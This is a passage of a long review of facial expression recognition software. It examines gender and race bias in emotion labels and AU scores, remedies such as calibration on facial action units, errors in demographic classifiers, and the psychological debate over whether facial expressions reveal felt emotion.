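If women smile more than men in a collection of photographs, they should get more "happy" labels. A bias exists only if a woman gets the label more often than a man with the same expression. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo use AUs to define "the same expression". The labels are unbiased if, once the AUs are fixed, the person's gender makes no further difference:

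$$P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AU6}, \text{AU12}, \text{man}) = P(\text{happy} \mid \text{AU6}, \text{AU12}, \text{woman})$$

Annotation bias is any departure from this equality. To measure it, Chen and Joo needed AU scores for tens of thousands of pictures, so they used OpenFace to score them. They first checked OpenFace on 24,600 EmotioNet pictures that expert coders had labeled. It was right on 85.9% of pictures of men and 86.0% of pictures of women for AU6 (raised cheeks), and on 88.7% and 88.5% for AU12 (raised lip corners).

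They then compared the labels given to men and women with the same OpenFace result. The next table gives the percentage of faces labeled "happy". KDEF and the Chicago Face Database are laboratory collections, and the others come from the internet. KDEF had too few faces with AU12 alone to compare.

| Collection | AU6 and AU12, men | AU6 and AU12, women | AU12 only, men | AU12 only, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
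| KDEF | 83.8 | 77.1 | – | – |
| Chicago Face Database | 88.4 | 89.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 |
| ExpW | 80.1 | 87.0 | 66.3 | 77.0 |
| RAF-DB | 80.8 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 86.8 |
| AffectNet, labeled by people | 77.8 | 86.0 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| AffectNet, labeled by a network | 90.7 | 93.4 | 81.1 | 87.3 |

Women get more "happy" labels than men in every internet collection, and all the gaps are statistically significant. Men get more "angry" labels than women with the same facial action units (AUs). Using forty raters per picture didn't prevent the gap in RAF-DB, because averaging removes random disagreement but not a tendency that the raters share. The network that labeled the second half of AffectNet was trained on the first half, and it also labels women "happy" more often.

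Chen and Joo attribute the better result in laboratory collections to experts having vetted the pictures. They also argue that because OpenFace is equally accurate for both sexes, any remaining difference must come from the raters. That conclusion doesn't follow when women smile more often than men. In the following example, OpenFace detects 85% of smiles and wrongly detects a smile on 10% of other faces, for both men and women.

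| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are smiling | 40% | 55% |
| OpenFace's accuracy | 88% | 87% |
| Share smiling among faces where OpenFace reports a smile | 85% | 91% |
| Share smiling among faces where it reports none | 10% | 17% |

A fair rater, who says "happy" exactly when the person is smiling, would still give women more "happy" labels in the last two rows, by six and seven points. The smiles that OpenFace misses are more often women's, simply because more women are smiling. The gaps in the real data are mostly between 3 and 12 points, so OpenFace's errors could explain a good part of them.

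Women seem to smile more in internet photographs. On the EmotioNet pictures, OpenFace had a higher F1 score for AU12, the action unit for smiling, in women (0.866) than in men (0.830), while its accuracy was the same for both. These figures imply that it correctly detected a smile in 37% of the women's pictures and 28% of the men's.

The laboratory collections can't settle the question. In KDEF, everyone posed the same set of expressions, so men and women smiled equally often and the measure's errors cancel out. Each picture is labelled with the expression the photographer asked for, so rater bias can't affect the labels. In the Chicago collection, the gap for AU12 alone is ten points, about as large as in AffectNet. It was not statistically significant, but that may be only because there were few pictures.

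Still, some annotation bias is probably real, though it is likely smaller than the table suggests. Chen and Joo cite earlier experiments in which people judged women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles were equally strong. Also, among RAF-DB faces with neither AU, men and women got the "happy" label about equally often (19.7% and 19.2%), whereas errors in the AU measurements should have produced a gap there too. For race, Chen and Joo found no systematic difference in the "happy" labels, but they call for a test on more balanced data because the collections are so heavily White.

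### Changing only the color or shape of a face

Researchers can set each AU in a generated face to a chosen strength, so they can compare exactly the same expression on Black and White faces, which they can't be sure of doing with photographs of real people. In *Exploring the Racial Bias in Pain Detection with a Computer Vision Model*, Fabi and colleagues gave generated European and African faces to a network that scores the AUs involved in pain. The network was trained mostly on White faces, yet it detected some of the AUs more easily in the African ones.

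Raina, Monares and colleagues then separated the effect of skin color from that of face shape in *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis using Synthetic Faces*. They generated men's faces with typically African or European features, and made a lighter copy of each African face and a darker copy of each European one. They varied ten AUs one at a time, nine in six steps from 0 to 100% and eye closure in two. The table shows how darker skin alone changed the pain network's scores. A dash means the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

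| AU | Movement | African features | European features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | brows lowered | lower | – |
| 6 | cheeks raised | higher | – |
| 7 | eyelids tightened | lower | lower |
| 10 | upper lip raised | higher | higher |
| 12 | lip corners pulled up | higher | – |
| 20 | lips stretched sideways | – | lower |
| 25 | lips parted | – | lower |
| 26 | jaw dropped | – | – |
| 43 | eyes closed | – | – |

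Darker skin raised some scores and lowered others, and only AU7 and AU10 changed in the same direction on both kinds of face. Raina and colleagues conclude that the racial make-up of the training data can't be the whole explanation. The mixed changes are weak support for this by themselves, since a network could score unfamiliar faces too high or too low. The earlier result is harder to explain by a lack of training pictures, because the network did better on the group it had seen less of. One possible reason is that shadows in skin folds may stand out less on dark skin and highlights may stand out more, which would hide some movements and emphasize others, but neither experiment tested this.

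Skin color also affected the scores of two emotion networks trained on AffectNet. Intel's OpenVINO model gave expressionless African faces higher scores for anger and lower scores for happiness than lighter copies of the same faces. Rhue's audit of basketball players found a shift in the same direction, but here the expressions were known to be identical. On faces with European features, darker skin made no significant difference. The other network gave faces with lighter skin higher scores for fear, whatever their features. It also gave the lightened African faces higher scores for disgust than European faces of a similar color, so face shape affected its scores too.

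These experiments are small, with one picture per AU, step and type of face (224 in total), so most of the AU results rest on six pairs of pictures. The significance tests show that the differences were consistent across those pairs, but they don't measure how large the differences were. All the faces are male and computer-generated. None of the three networks is part of OpenFace, DeepFace, Py-Feat or LibreFace, although OpenFace 3.0 uses the same family of network as the model that reacted to fear and disgust.

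The comparison also leaves out errors in finding the face. MTCNN, the detector in OpenFace 2.0, sometimes missed the dark-skinned faces or misplaced the box around them. Raina and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing the box from the lighter copy, which isn't possible with real people.

### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest remedy is to rebalance the training data by discarding pictures from the larger groups, but this leaves less data to train on. To balance AffectNet by race, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had to leave out Indian and Southeast Asian faces and cut each of the other five groups to 14,910 pictures. This kept about a quarter of the collection, with only 173 pictures of disgust per group. Their experiments on race used training sets about an eighth the size of those on gender, and the error rate was 8% higher.

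Reweighting keeps all the pictures but makes those from small groups count for more. Gaya-Morey and colleagues weighted pictures by age, which made their networks more accurate on older people, particularly for the expressions the networks most often got wrong. Maps of the pixels that influenced the networks' answers showed that the networks also relied on more relevant parts of the face for each age group. But neither rebalancing nor reweighting corrects biased labels. If raters call a woman's faint smile happy and a man's neutral, that bias remains even when the collection has equal numbers of women and men.

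Researchers can change the labels instead. Chen and Joo trained a network on ExpW and tested it on pictures from the Chicago Face Database, in which 36.3% of the faces of each sex were happy. The network classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. Chen and Joo then switched randomly chosen labels in ExpW until men and women with the same facial action units (AUs) were equally likely to be labelled "happy". A network trained on the new labels classified 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men as happy. Its training data was also a subset with equal numbers for each combination of gender and AUs, so balancing may explain some of the improvement. Switching labels at random makes some correct labels wrong, and Chen and Joo warn that training on falsified data could have legal consequences.

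Adversarial training changes the features that the network extracts, but not the labels. A second classifier is trained to predict the person's gender from those features, and the features are adjusted until the prediction fails. The network should then be unable to treat men and women differently. However, gender is difficult to hide completely because hair, makeup and jaw shape all indicate it.

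Chen and Joo's own method, calibration on AUs, uses the movements to decide which faces the network should treat alike. For each training picture $a$, it takes a picture $s$ with the same AUs and a picture $d$ with different ones. If $f$ stands for the features that the network extracts, training adds the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert f(a)-f(s)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(d)\rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

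The penalty is zero once $d$ is farther from $a$ than $s$ is by at least the margin $\alpha$. A smiling man and a smiling woman therefore end up close together even if their labels differ. Another setting determines how much weight the penalty gets relative to agreement with the labels.

Chen and Joo compared the methods using two networks, and trained the smaller one on fewer pictures. The table shows how many percentage points more often each network labeled women as happy than men, on test pictures where women and men were happy equally often.

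| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial, gradient projection | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| One output per combination of gender and expression | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Separate outputs for men and women | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Calibration on AUs | 0.6 | 2.8 |

Calibration reduced the gap most in both networks, by 89% and 64%. The results varied a good deal between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points for the calibrated ResNet-50 and 3.5 points without any remedy. The comparison reports the gap but not accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the fairer networks lost. Accuracy matters here because a network that labeled faces at random would also have no gap.

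Calibration also depends on the AU scores being equally good for every group. OpenFace's smile scores are about equally good for men and women, but its scores seem to be worse for older people. If developers used them to calibrate a network for age, errors in the scores could become errors in the emotion labels.

All of these remedies require training a new network, and all except discarding pictures also require access to the training process. Someone who downloads DeepFace or OpenFace therefore can't apply them to the finished program.

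### When software decides who belongs to which group

Many of the analyses above are partly circular because researchers used a face-analysis program to sort people by race or gender, then compared the labels or another program's results across those groups.

DeepFace is a poor choice for sorting faces by race and gender. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, compared it with FairFace on 739 photographs from the Chicago Face Database. DeepFace got race right for 70% of them and gender for 81%, while FairFace reached 87% and 97%. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a smaller difference on 1,832 computer-generated faces, where DeepFace reached 88% for race and 93% for gender, and FairFace 96% and 99.7%. That test used only four racial categories and left out Latino and Middle Eastern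 faces, which are among the hardest to classify.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFace may be biased but argue that its errors "affect all groups equally" and so leave their comparisons valid. This seems inconsistent with their own figures. DeepFace classified 38% of the people in the four collections as women, or about 153,000 of the 405,000 in the training sets. AffectNet supplies roughly 280,000 of those pictures, and FairFace classified 143,000 of the people in them as women. If both programs were right, only about 10,000 of the remaining 120,000 or so people would be women, or 8%, which is implausibly low for pictures gathered from the internet.

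The figures make sense if DeepFace mistakes many women for men but seldom mistakes men for women. If it classified one woman in four as a man and made no mistakes with men, a collection with equal numbers of each would appear to be 37.5% female, almost exactly what Hosseini and colleagues report. *Unmasking LAION-5B* compares the programs more directly, using both on the same 79,902 faces from a huge collection of internet pictures. FairFace classified 57 to 61% of the faces as male and DeepFace more than 70%, which is consistent with about the same error rate. The results also differed for Black women, who were underrepresented according to DeepFace and slightly overrepresented according to FairFace.

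The errors also vary by age and race. According to Hosseini and colleagues, only 0.3% of the people in the emotion collections are under 16. But when Wei and colleagues tested the programs on FG-NET, which they used to check age estimates for children and teenagers, DeepFace put just 23% of the faces in the correct one of five age bands, compared with 86% for FairFace. Many children in the emotion collections may therefore have been counted as adults. On its developers' benchmark, FairFace identified race correctly for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of others.

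*Faces of Fairness* tested all seven networks on the same pictures, with the same mistakes in how people were grouped, so its ranking of the networks from least to most biased could still be roughly right. The size of each network's bias and the comparison between collections are much less certain.

The most serious problem arises if the sorting program relies on facial expression to classify people as women or men. In this example, half of the women and half of the men are smiling. The program mislabels 10% of the smiling women and 40% of the unsmiling women as men, and labels every man correctly.

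| | Smiling | Not smiling | Share smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 men | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Labeled "woman" | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| Labeled "man" | 550 | 700 | 44% |

The audit would report that women smile far more than men, even though there is no difference. DeepFace may well make this kind of error. It classified 48% of happy faces as women in the four collections combined, while FairFace classified 60% as women in AffectNet. For angry faces, the figures were 17% and 28%. DeepFace's share of women was therefore about four fifths of FairFace's among happy faces, but only about three fifths among angry ones. The two sets of pictures overlap but aren't identical, so this suggests an error but doesn't prove it. FairFace seems less vulnerable, since it correctly identified at least 97% of women for each of six emotions in the generated faces that Wei and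 colleagues tested.

Using two programs to classify people by gender doesn't guard against bias in the emotion labels if those labels come from a single source. *Unmasking LAION-5B* reports that men are overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones, and treats the agreement between DeepFace and FairFace as evidence that this pattern is deeply embedded in the dataset. But one network, Emo-AffectNet, supplied all the emotion labels. If it has learned that angry faces are usually male, as a network could from AffectNet, it would help create the pattern even if the other two programs classified gender accurately.

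Human raters can replace the software for identifying some groups but not all. In a study by Wei and colleagues, 19 people judged 300 generated faces and chose the intended group for 96% of the Asian faces, 97% of the Black faces and 89% of the White faces. They labeled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino. The image generators may have made these groups look too similar. For real people, self-reports are more reliable, but a collection of pictures from the internet can't provide them.

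## Do the scores show what a person feels?

Pictures from the internet don't come with self-reports of emotion, so a program trained on them learns to predict which label raters would choose. If the program showed no group differences, that would mean only that it matched raters' labels equally well for every group. It wouldn't show that the raters were right about how people feel, which psychologists have debated for decades.

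### From pixels to feelings

Inferring what a person feels from a video takes three steps: from pixels to a facial movement, from the movement to a perceived emotion, and from the perceived emotion to a felt one. Researchers can confirm the movement with FACS coders or electrodes and the perceived emotion with raters, but they mostly have to ask the person what they feel.

DeepFace and the other programs that return emotion labels predict a human rater's label directly from an image's pixels, so even 100% accuracy on AffectNet would not be evidence of what the people pictured felt.

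OpenFace 2.0 scores facial movements, and researchers decide what those movements say about a person's feelings or mental state. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* used AU6 and AU12 as signs of satisfaction, on the grounds that a satisfied face is similar to a happy one. It used AUs 4, 5, 7 and 23 as signs of concentration because an earlier study had found that people in deep focus can look angry. That is a reasonable guess about students in a lecture, but someone studying a political debate might count the same lowered brow as anger, and OpenFace would give it the same score.

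Validation studies can also fail to test whether an expression shows what a person feels. In *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019) had 80 young adults copy reference photographs of six emotions. The participants practiced in front of a mirror and repeated each pose, with feedback from an experimenter, until it matched the photograph well enough. FaceReader 7 correctly labeled 80% of the emotional expressions. The participants didn't have to feel the emotions, so the study tested how well the program recognizes poses. FaceReader is also based on the same theory of emotion that the poses illustrate, so the test couldn't have revealed a fault in the theory.

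*Faking It Isn't Making It* separates three questions that researchers often confuse: how people produce expressions, how accurately observers read felt emotion from them, and how observers respond to a face's appearance regardless of what the person feels. Posed pictures are of little use for studying accuracy, because the person posing may have no relevant feeling for observers to identify.

### What psychologists think a face shows

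According to Paul Ekman's basic-emotion view, people evolved a small set of emotions, each with a distinctive facial signal that is the same everywhere. In Skiendziel and colleagues' summary of this view, a particular pattern of muscle activity can serve as a criterion for the presence of an emotion. The usual list is happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise, with contempt as a disputed seventh.

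The theory allows for angry people who don't scowl, because people also follow "display rules", their culture's norms about which feelings to show and to whom. It also covers only some expressions. In a reply to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a critic of the theory, the Paul Ekman Group stresses that Darwin considered only a specific set of expressions universal. If the theory is right, a scowl is good but fallible evidence of anger, and a program that recognized scowls perfectly would often be right that the person was angry.

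In *Not in My Face*, a review of 96 papers, Mattioli and Cabitza (2024) note that this model is easy to implement in software. A classifier needs a fixed list of categories, and the theory provides one. They also mention that scholars have proposed more than ninety definitions of emotion over the centuries, few of which would be as easy to turn into a classifier's seven categories.

*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, an evolutionary account, lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude among the emotions that seem to have no distinctive facial expression. It argues that an emotion has an expression only if showing it to others tended to benefit our ancestors. For example, a parent can protect a child by showing fear of a dangerous animal, whereas a colleague gains little by showing envy.

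The psychologists Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli argue that facial movements signal what people intend or what they want from others. In their behavioral-ecology view, people smile to invite friendly contact and scowl to warn someone to back off, and they can do either while feeling many different things. Crivelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face labeled "fear" in Western textbooks as a threat.

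Smiles may depend more on whether a person is interacting with someone than on how happy they are. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies by Crivelli and others of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with raised cheeks, the supposed sign of real enjoyment. All eight in the smaller study were interacting with someone when they smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the fighter reported being. If nearly all the winners were happy, a program that detected these smiles perfectly would still have missed about four in five of the happy fighters. However, other field studies have found more of the expected expressions, and a fighter who has just won may be exhausted as well as happy.

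Both theories can often explain the same behavior. In an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole, preschool children received a beautifully wrapped gift that turned out to be disappointing, such as broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who gave it, but many slumped their shoulders, looked down and complained about the gift. Ekman could say that the children were masking their disappointment, while Fridlund could say that they were smiling to be polite to the adult. Under either explanation, a program would label the children as happy.

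Barrett's own theory of constructed emotion treats "anger" as a name for varied episodes that need not share a facial or bodily pattern. The same person might shout in traffic, go quiet in a meeting and smile coldly at a rival. Better detection of AUs wouldn't be enough to recognize anger, because a program would also need to know the situation. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) observe in *The emotion–facial expression link* that the developers of several recognition tools took the link between feelings and expressions for granted while psychologists were still debating it.

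### How often the expected expression appears

Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies of adults, children, babies and people blind from birth. They looked for reliability, meaning that people usually scowl when angry, and for specificity, meaning that they seldom scowl otherwise. Someone who uses the software has the opposite problem: the program has found a scowl, and the user wants to know how likely it is that the person is angry. That probability depends on reliability, specificity and how common anger is:

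$$P(\text{anger} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{anger})\,P(\text{anger})}{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{anger})\,P(\text{anger}) + P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{no anger})\,P(\text{no anger})}$$

Suppose a man is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 20% of his angry moments. If he also scowls during 5% of his other moments, because he is concentrating or facing the sun, only 17% of his scowls happen when he is angry. If he scowls during 1% of his other moments, the figure is 51%. Specificity, which is how rarely an expression appears without the emotion, therefore matters a great deal, but researchers know least about it. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report it.

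Barrett and colleagues judge the reported reliability to be weak. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but much less often than the textbook expressions suggest. In one study, researchers filmed families at home over four days and looked at situations likely to make children angry, such as arguments with siblings or refused requests. Children raised their voices 42% of the time and scowled 16% of the time, so a program that detected raised voices would have picked up more of these situations than one that detected scowls.

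Studies that try to provoke emotions in babies are weak evidence for or against the idea that faces show feelings, because nobody knows what the babies felt. When researchers held one-year-olds' arms down to make them angry, 24% made the expected angry face, 54% made the face for surprise and 25% the one for joy. When a masked stranger approached, 13% looked afraid and 37% joyful, but some may have enjoyed the mask. Barrett and colleagues also object to an older study in which researchers took a cookie away from babies and read their scowls as anger without knowing what they felt.

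Posed expressions match the textbook ones more closely than spontaneous expressions do. In one study, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed how they would express 22 emotions. The evidence for a shared pose was moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise. Barrett and colleagues found that the facial movements people make spontaneously during emotional episodes match the textbook expressions much less. They conclude that the textbook expressions are stereotypes, meaning oversimplified beliefs about what emotions look like.

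Shared beliefs about how emotions look on the face can make software seem better at recognizing emotion than it is. If actors scowl to portray anger and raters label the scowls "angry", a network that learns to apply the same label will score well on the test whether or not angry people usually scowl.

### A meta-analysis and a reply

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies of how closely the six basic emotions are associated with their expected expressions.

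| What the studies compared | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Emotion and the full expression, coded with FACS | 0.13 |
| Emotion and the full or partial expression, coded with FACS or another system | 0.23 |
| Intensity of reported emotion and intensity of expression (correlation) | 0.30 |

In an earlier version of the analysis, which Barrett and colleagues cite, co-occurrence was the share of emotional episodes in which the expected expression appeared. If 0.13 is read the same way, the full expression appeared in about one episode in eight. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their expected expressions.

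*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data, on the grounds that the association is strong compared with other effects in psychology. It calculates that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology.

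The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the numbers with. A correlation of 0.30 means that the expression explains 9% of the variance in the feeling. Another way to judge it is to take two people at random and guess that the one with the stronger expression has the stronger feeling. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the guess is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

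With $r = 0.30$, that is 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of this size can support a theory that predicts some association, but it is little help in reading one person's feelings from a video.

The reply's stronger point is that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analysis left out studies that followed the same people across several emotional episodes. Some people have more expressive faces than others, which can hide a close link between feeling and expression when different people are compared, as in these invented ratings from 0 to 10.

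| | Happiness, Monday | Smile, Monday | Happiness, Friday | Smile, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

Ann and Ben each smile more on the day they feel happier, so following either of them shows a perfect link between smiling and happiness. But Ben is happier than Ann and smiles less, so comparing their smiles would wrongly suggest that Ann is happier. If real people are like this, a smile score could track changes in one person's happiness even if it is a poor guide to which of two people is happier. According to the reply, including studies of changes within individuals, along with some on amusement that the main analysis of happiness left out, would probably make the observed effects larger.

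The psychologist Jessica Tracy and her co-authors criticized Barrett's review in a commentary, which the Association for Psychological Science summarizes in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They argue that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one to one. They also propose measuring the voice, body and head movements as well as the face. OpenFace returns head pose, but none of the four free toolkits analyzes the voice.

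### Six million videos

The most ambitious evidence that expressions carry similar meanings everywhere comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), which used neural networks to study 6 million videos from 144 countries. One network scored the faces for 16 labels, such as "amusement", "pain" and "triumph". Another identified the social context, such as a wedding or a practical joke. Cowen and Keltner then checked which expressions went with which contexts in each of 12 world regions, and found that 70% of the pattern was the same across regions. For example, faces labeled "triumph" often appeared at sporting events wherever the video came from.

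The network that identified contexts could have used people's faces to do so, which would make the result circular. To rule this out, Cowen and Keltner used another network to infer the context of 3 million of the videos from their titles and descriptions alone. The associations were similar, though slightly weaker.

The expression labels are a bigger problem, as Barrett points out in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. English speakers in India watched 186,744 short YouTube clips and labelled them from a list of emotion words, making 273,599 ratings, or about one and a half per clip. Barrett objects that all the raters came from one region and culture, and that they had to choose words like "anger" rather than descriptions like "scowl". Because the network was trained on these labels, it applied the raters' beliefs about faces to people worldwide.

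The study therefore shows that faces that look triumphant to these raters turn up in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that facial movements aren't random, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each culture invents its own. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The network also associated the label "pain" with weight lifting, and a weight lifter with a contorted face may mainly feel effort or pride. Cowen told Scientific American that the study doesn't claim to infer feelings from facial movements.

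Nor does the result favor Ekman over Fridlund. People at weddings everywhere have reasons to be happy, and also have guests to welcome.

### Comparing faces with self-reports

Tests of software scores against people's own reports are much rarer than tests against raters. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) ran a very large one, reported in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, using their own network rather than a free toolkit. They showed people 2,185 short videos of emotional scenes such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Participants filmed themselves with a webcam and chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt, producing 45,231 recordings, most of them from North America, Europe and Japan.

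The network scored each face for 30 labels, and human raters judged it on 42. Cowen and colleagues used both sets of scores to predict what viewers in the same country had felt, on average, during each video. Using either set alone gave similar results.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predicted with average feeling, from one viewer's face | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| The same, from the average of many viewers' faces | 0.70 | 0.80 |
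| Share of the relevant variance in average expression captured by one face | 14.5% | 3.1% |

Many faces together were a much better guide than one face, which was a poor guide because people react so differently to the same video that one reaction shows little of the common response. In the United States, the last row implies that a single viewer's face correlates with the average face at only √0.145 = 0.38. Multiplying this by 0.70 gives 0.27, almost exactly the 0.26 in the first row.

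Averaging removes these individual differences. If one face captures a share $s$ of the variance, the average of $N$ faces captures

$$\frac{N s}{1 + (N-1)\,s}$$

By this formula, it takes 24 American viewers or about 125 Japanese viewers to capture 80% of the variance. A film studio could therefore learn a lot about whether a scene is funny by scoring the faces of a large test audience, but a therapist would learn much less from scoring the face of a single patient.

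The figure of 0.26 is the correlation between the predictions from a person's face and the reports of other viewers, not that person's own report. Cowen and colleagues made this comparison to separate shared reactions from individual ones. The correlation with a person's own report could well be higher, since someone who laughs at a video that bores everyone else is probably amused. However, Cowen and colleagues also told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, an instruction they added after some people in a pilot study said they had held back. People watching videos alone without such instructions would probably show less.

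The reports contained 21 distinct kinds of feeling, and facial expressions predicted at least 12 of them. Many videos evoked blends, such as amusement with joy or anger with fear. DeepFace's percentages can't represent a strong blend properly, because two emotions can't both score above 50%.

A model trained on viewers in one country worked poorly in the other until Cowen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each country. Expressions of joy and disgust, among others, were much more intense in North America and Europe than in Japan, although people reported similar feelings. A researcher who compared the raw scores might conclude that Japanese viewers felt less joy. Cowen and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural norms about showing emotion, and they may be right. But only 61 people took part in Japan, and the raters and the network may also have underrated Japanese expressions,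 just as DeepFace missed smiles on Taiwanese faces.

Self-reports also have weaknesses. People can misjudge their feelings, and those with alexithymia have trouble describing them. Translation is another difficulty. Across the 2,185 videos, English and Japanese reports of amusement, fear and sadness correlated at above 0.9 after an adjustment for noise, but reports of arousal (how activated people felt) didn't correlate.

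Errors in the reports make the link between face and feeling look weaker than it is. If researchers know how reliable both measures are, they can estimate the correlation without this noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{face}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{report}}}}$$

Assuming hypothetical reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 for the two measures, correcting for measurement error would raise the meta-analysis's correlation from 0.30 to 0.40. Measurement error could therefore hide part of the link, but the reliabilities would have to be very low for the corrected correlation to be strong.

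Heart rate, sweating and blood pressure can be measured without asking people to describe their feelings, but they don't identify emotions. Siegel (2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of such responses. Emotions raised 59.4% of the measures, but the pattern didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same, according to Barrett and colleagues. A facial score that correlates with heart rate may therefore track how aroused someone is without showing whether the person is angry, afraid or delighted.

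### What remains after several weak links

Researchers sometimes defend a smile score by citing its correlation with muscle activity, but a muscle shows only that the face moved. To get from the score to the feeling, they also need the correlation between muscle activity and happiness. Suppose the score correlates 0.5 with muscle activity, close to what the electromyography study found for OpenFace and FaceReader, and muscle activity correlates 0.4 with felt happiness. The 0.4 is only an illustration. If nothing else links the score to the feeling, the two correlations multiply:

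$$r_{\text{score, feeling}} = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$$

The score then explains 0.2² = 4% of the variance in happiness. Of two people, the one with the higher score would be the happier one 56% of the time. Using the meta-analysis's 0.30 instead of 0.4 lowers the correlation to 0.15 and the share of variance explained to about 2%.

The condition that nothing else links them is important. Without it, correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 put only loose limits on the third one:

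$$0.5 \times 0.4 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.5^2)(1-0.4^2)} = 0.2 \pm 0.79$$

That allows a correlation anywhere from −0.59 to 0.99. A program might do better than 0.2 if it also picked up wrinkles around the eyes that the electrode on the cheek missed. It might also do better for a bad reason, such as people who enjoy a film leaning towards the screen, which makes their faces larger in the image and their smiles easier to detect. The multiplied figure is a sensible starting point until someone measures the correlation directly.

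By the same arithmetic, software can read positive feelings better than negative ones because it measures smiles better than frowns. Suppose joy and anger are equally visible on the face, with a correlation of 0.3 between feeling and movement. If a program's smile scores correlate 0.8 with the true movement and its frown scores 0.4, the smile scores will correlate 0.24 with joy and the frown scores 0.12 with anger. A researcher might conclude that people hide their anger, when the program just measures frowns badly. OpenFace detects smiles far better than frowns in conversation, so any study that uses it is biased toward finding a stronger link for positive feelings. The meta-analysis gives no reason to think that positive feelings show more clearly on the face, since Durán and Fernández-Dols found the closest link for disgust and the weakest for surprise.

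### Claims about smiling and displayed emotion

Many research questions don't require inferring what people feel. A psychologist who reports that patients smiled more often after treatment needs to show that the program agrees with human coders about AU12 in this kind of video, and equally well before and after treatment. Whether the patients smiled from joy or politeness doesn't affect the claim.

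For a claim about displayed emotion, the program's scores must also match the judgments of people who look at the same faces. In a study of how voters respond to a candidate's face, perceived emotion is the right thing to measure, because voters can't observe the candidate's feelings either. If voters see more happiness in a woman's smile than in a man's, the study should capture that tendency, but the software can do so only if the people who labeled its training images resemble the voters.

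Such a claim held up fairly well in *The Delaware Pain Database*, which combined several AUs into a pain index and compared it with untrained raters' judgments of how much pain each face showed. In an initial subset of the pictures, the index correlated 0.75 with the ratings when human coders scored the AUs and 0.58 when OpenFace did. Over the full collection, the correlation with OpenFace's scores was 0.48, so the index explained about a quarter of the variance in perceived pain even though OpenFace made obvious mistakes. In a test sample, for example, it found raised cheeks in 68% of the pictures without pain, while the coders found them in 20%. The index would give the same score to someone in severe pain and to an actor who imitated the expression perfectly.

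Researchers studying felt emotion need reports from the people on camera, collected in the situation they are studying. The recordings also have to include times when the emotion was absent, or the researchers can't tell how often the expression appears without it. Even a good result may not carry over to other situations. A smile score that tracks amusement in people watching comedies by themselves could fail in job interviews, where applicants smile to be liked.

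## How do errors in the scores distort research findings?

Researchers usually use the scores to compare averages, such as how often two groups smile, or to test whether an expression predicts something else. The effect of errors on these results depends on whether the score is the outcome or a predictor, and on whether errors are equally common in every group.

### Errors that weaken a real effect

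Suppose a smile score is the person's true smile intensity plus a random error unrelated to anything else in the study. If the score is the outcome, as in a comparison of smiling during two films, the errors average out within each group, so the estimated difference is right on average, though less precise. If half the variance in scores within each group is error, the study needs twice as many participants for the same precision.

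Random error does more harm when the score is the predictor, as in a study of whether candidates who smile more win more votes. The candidates with the highest scores are partly those whose errors happened to be positive, so they smiled less than their scores suggest. If $b$ is the true slope, $\sigma_x^2$ the variance of true smiling and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the errors, the estimated slope is on average

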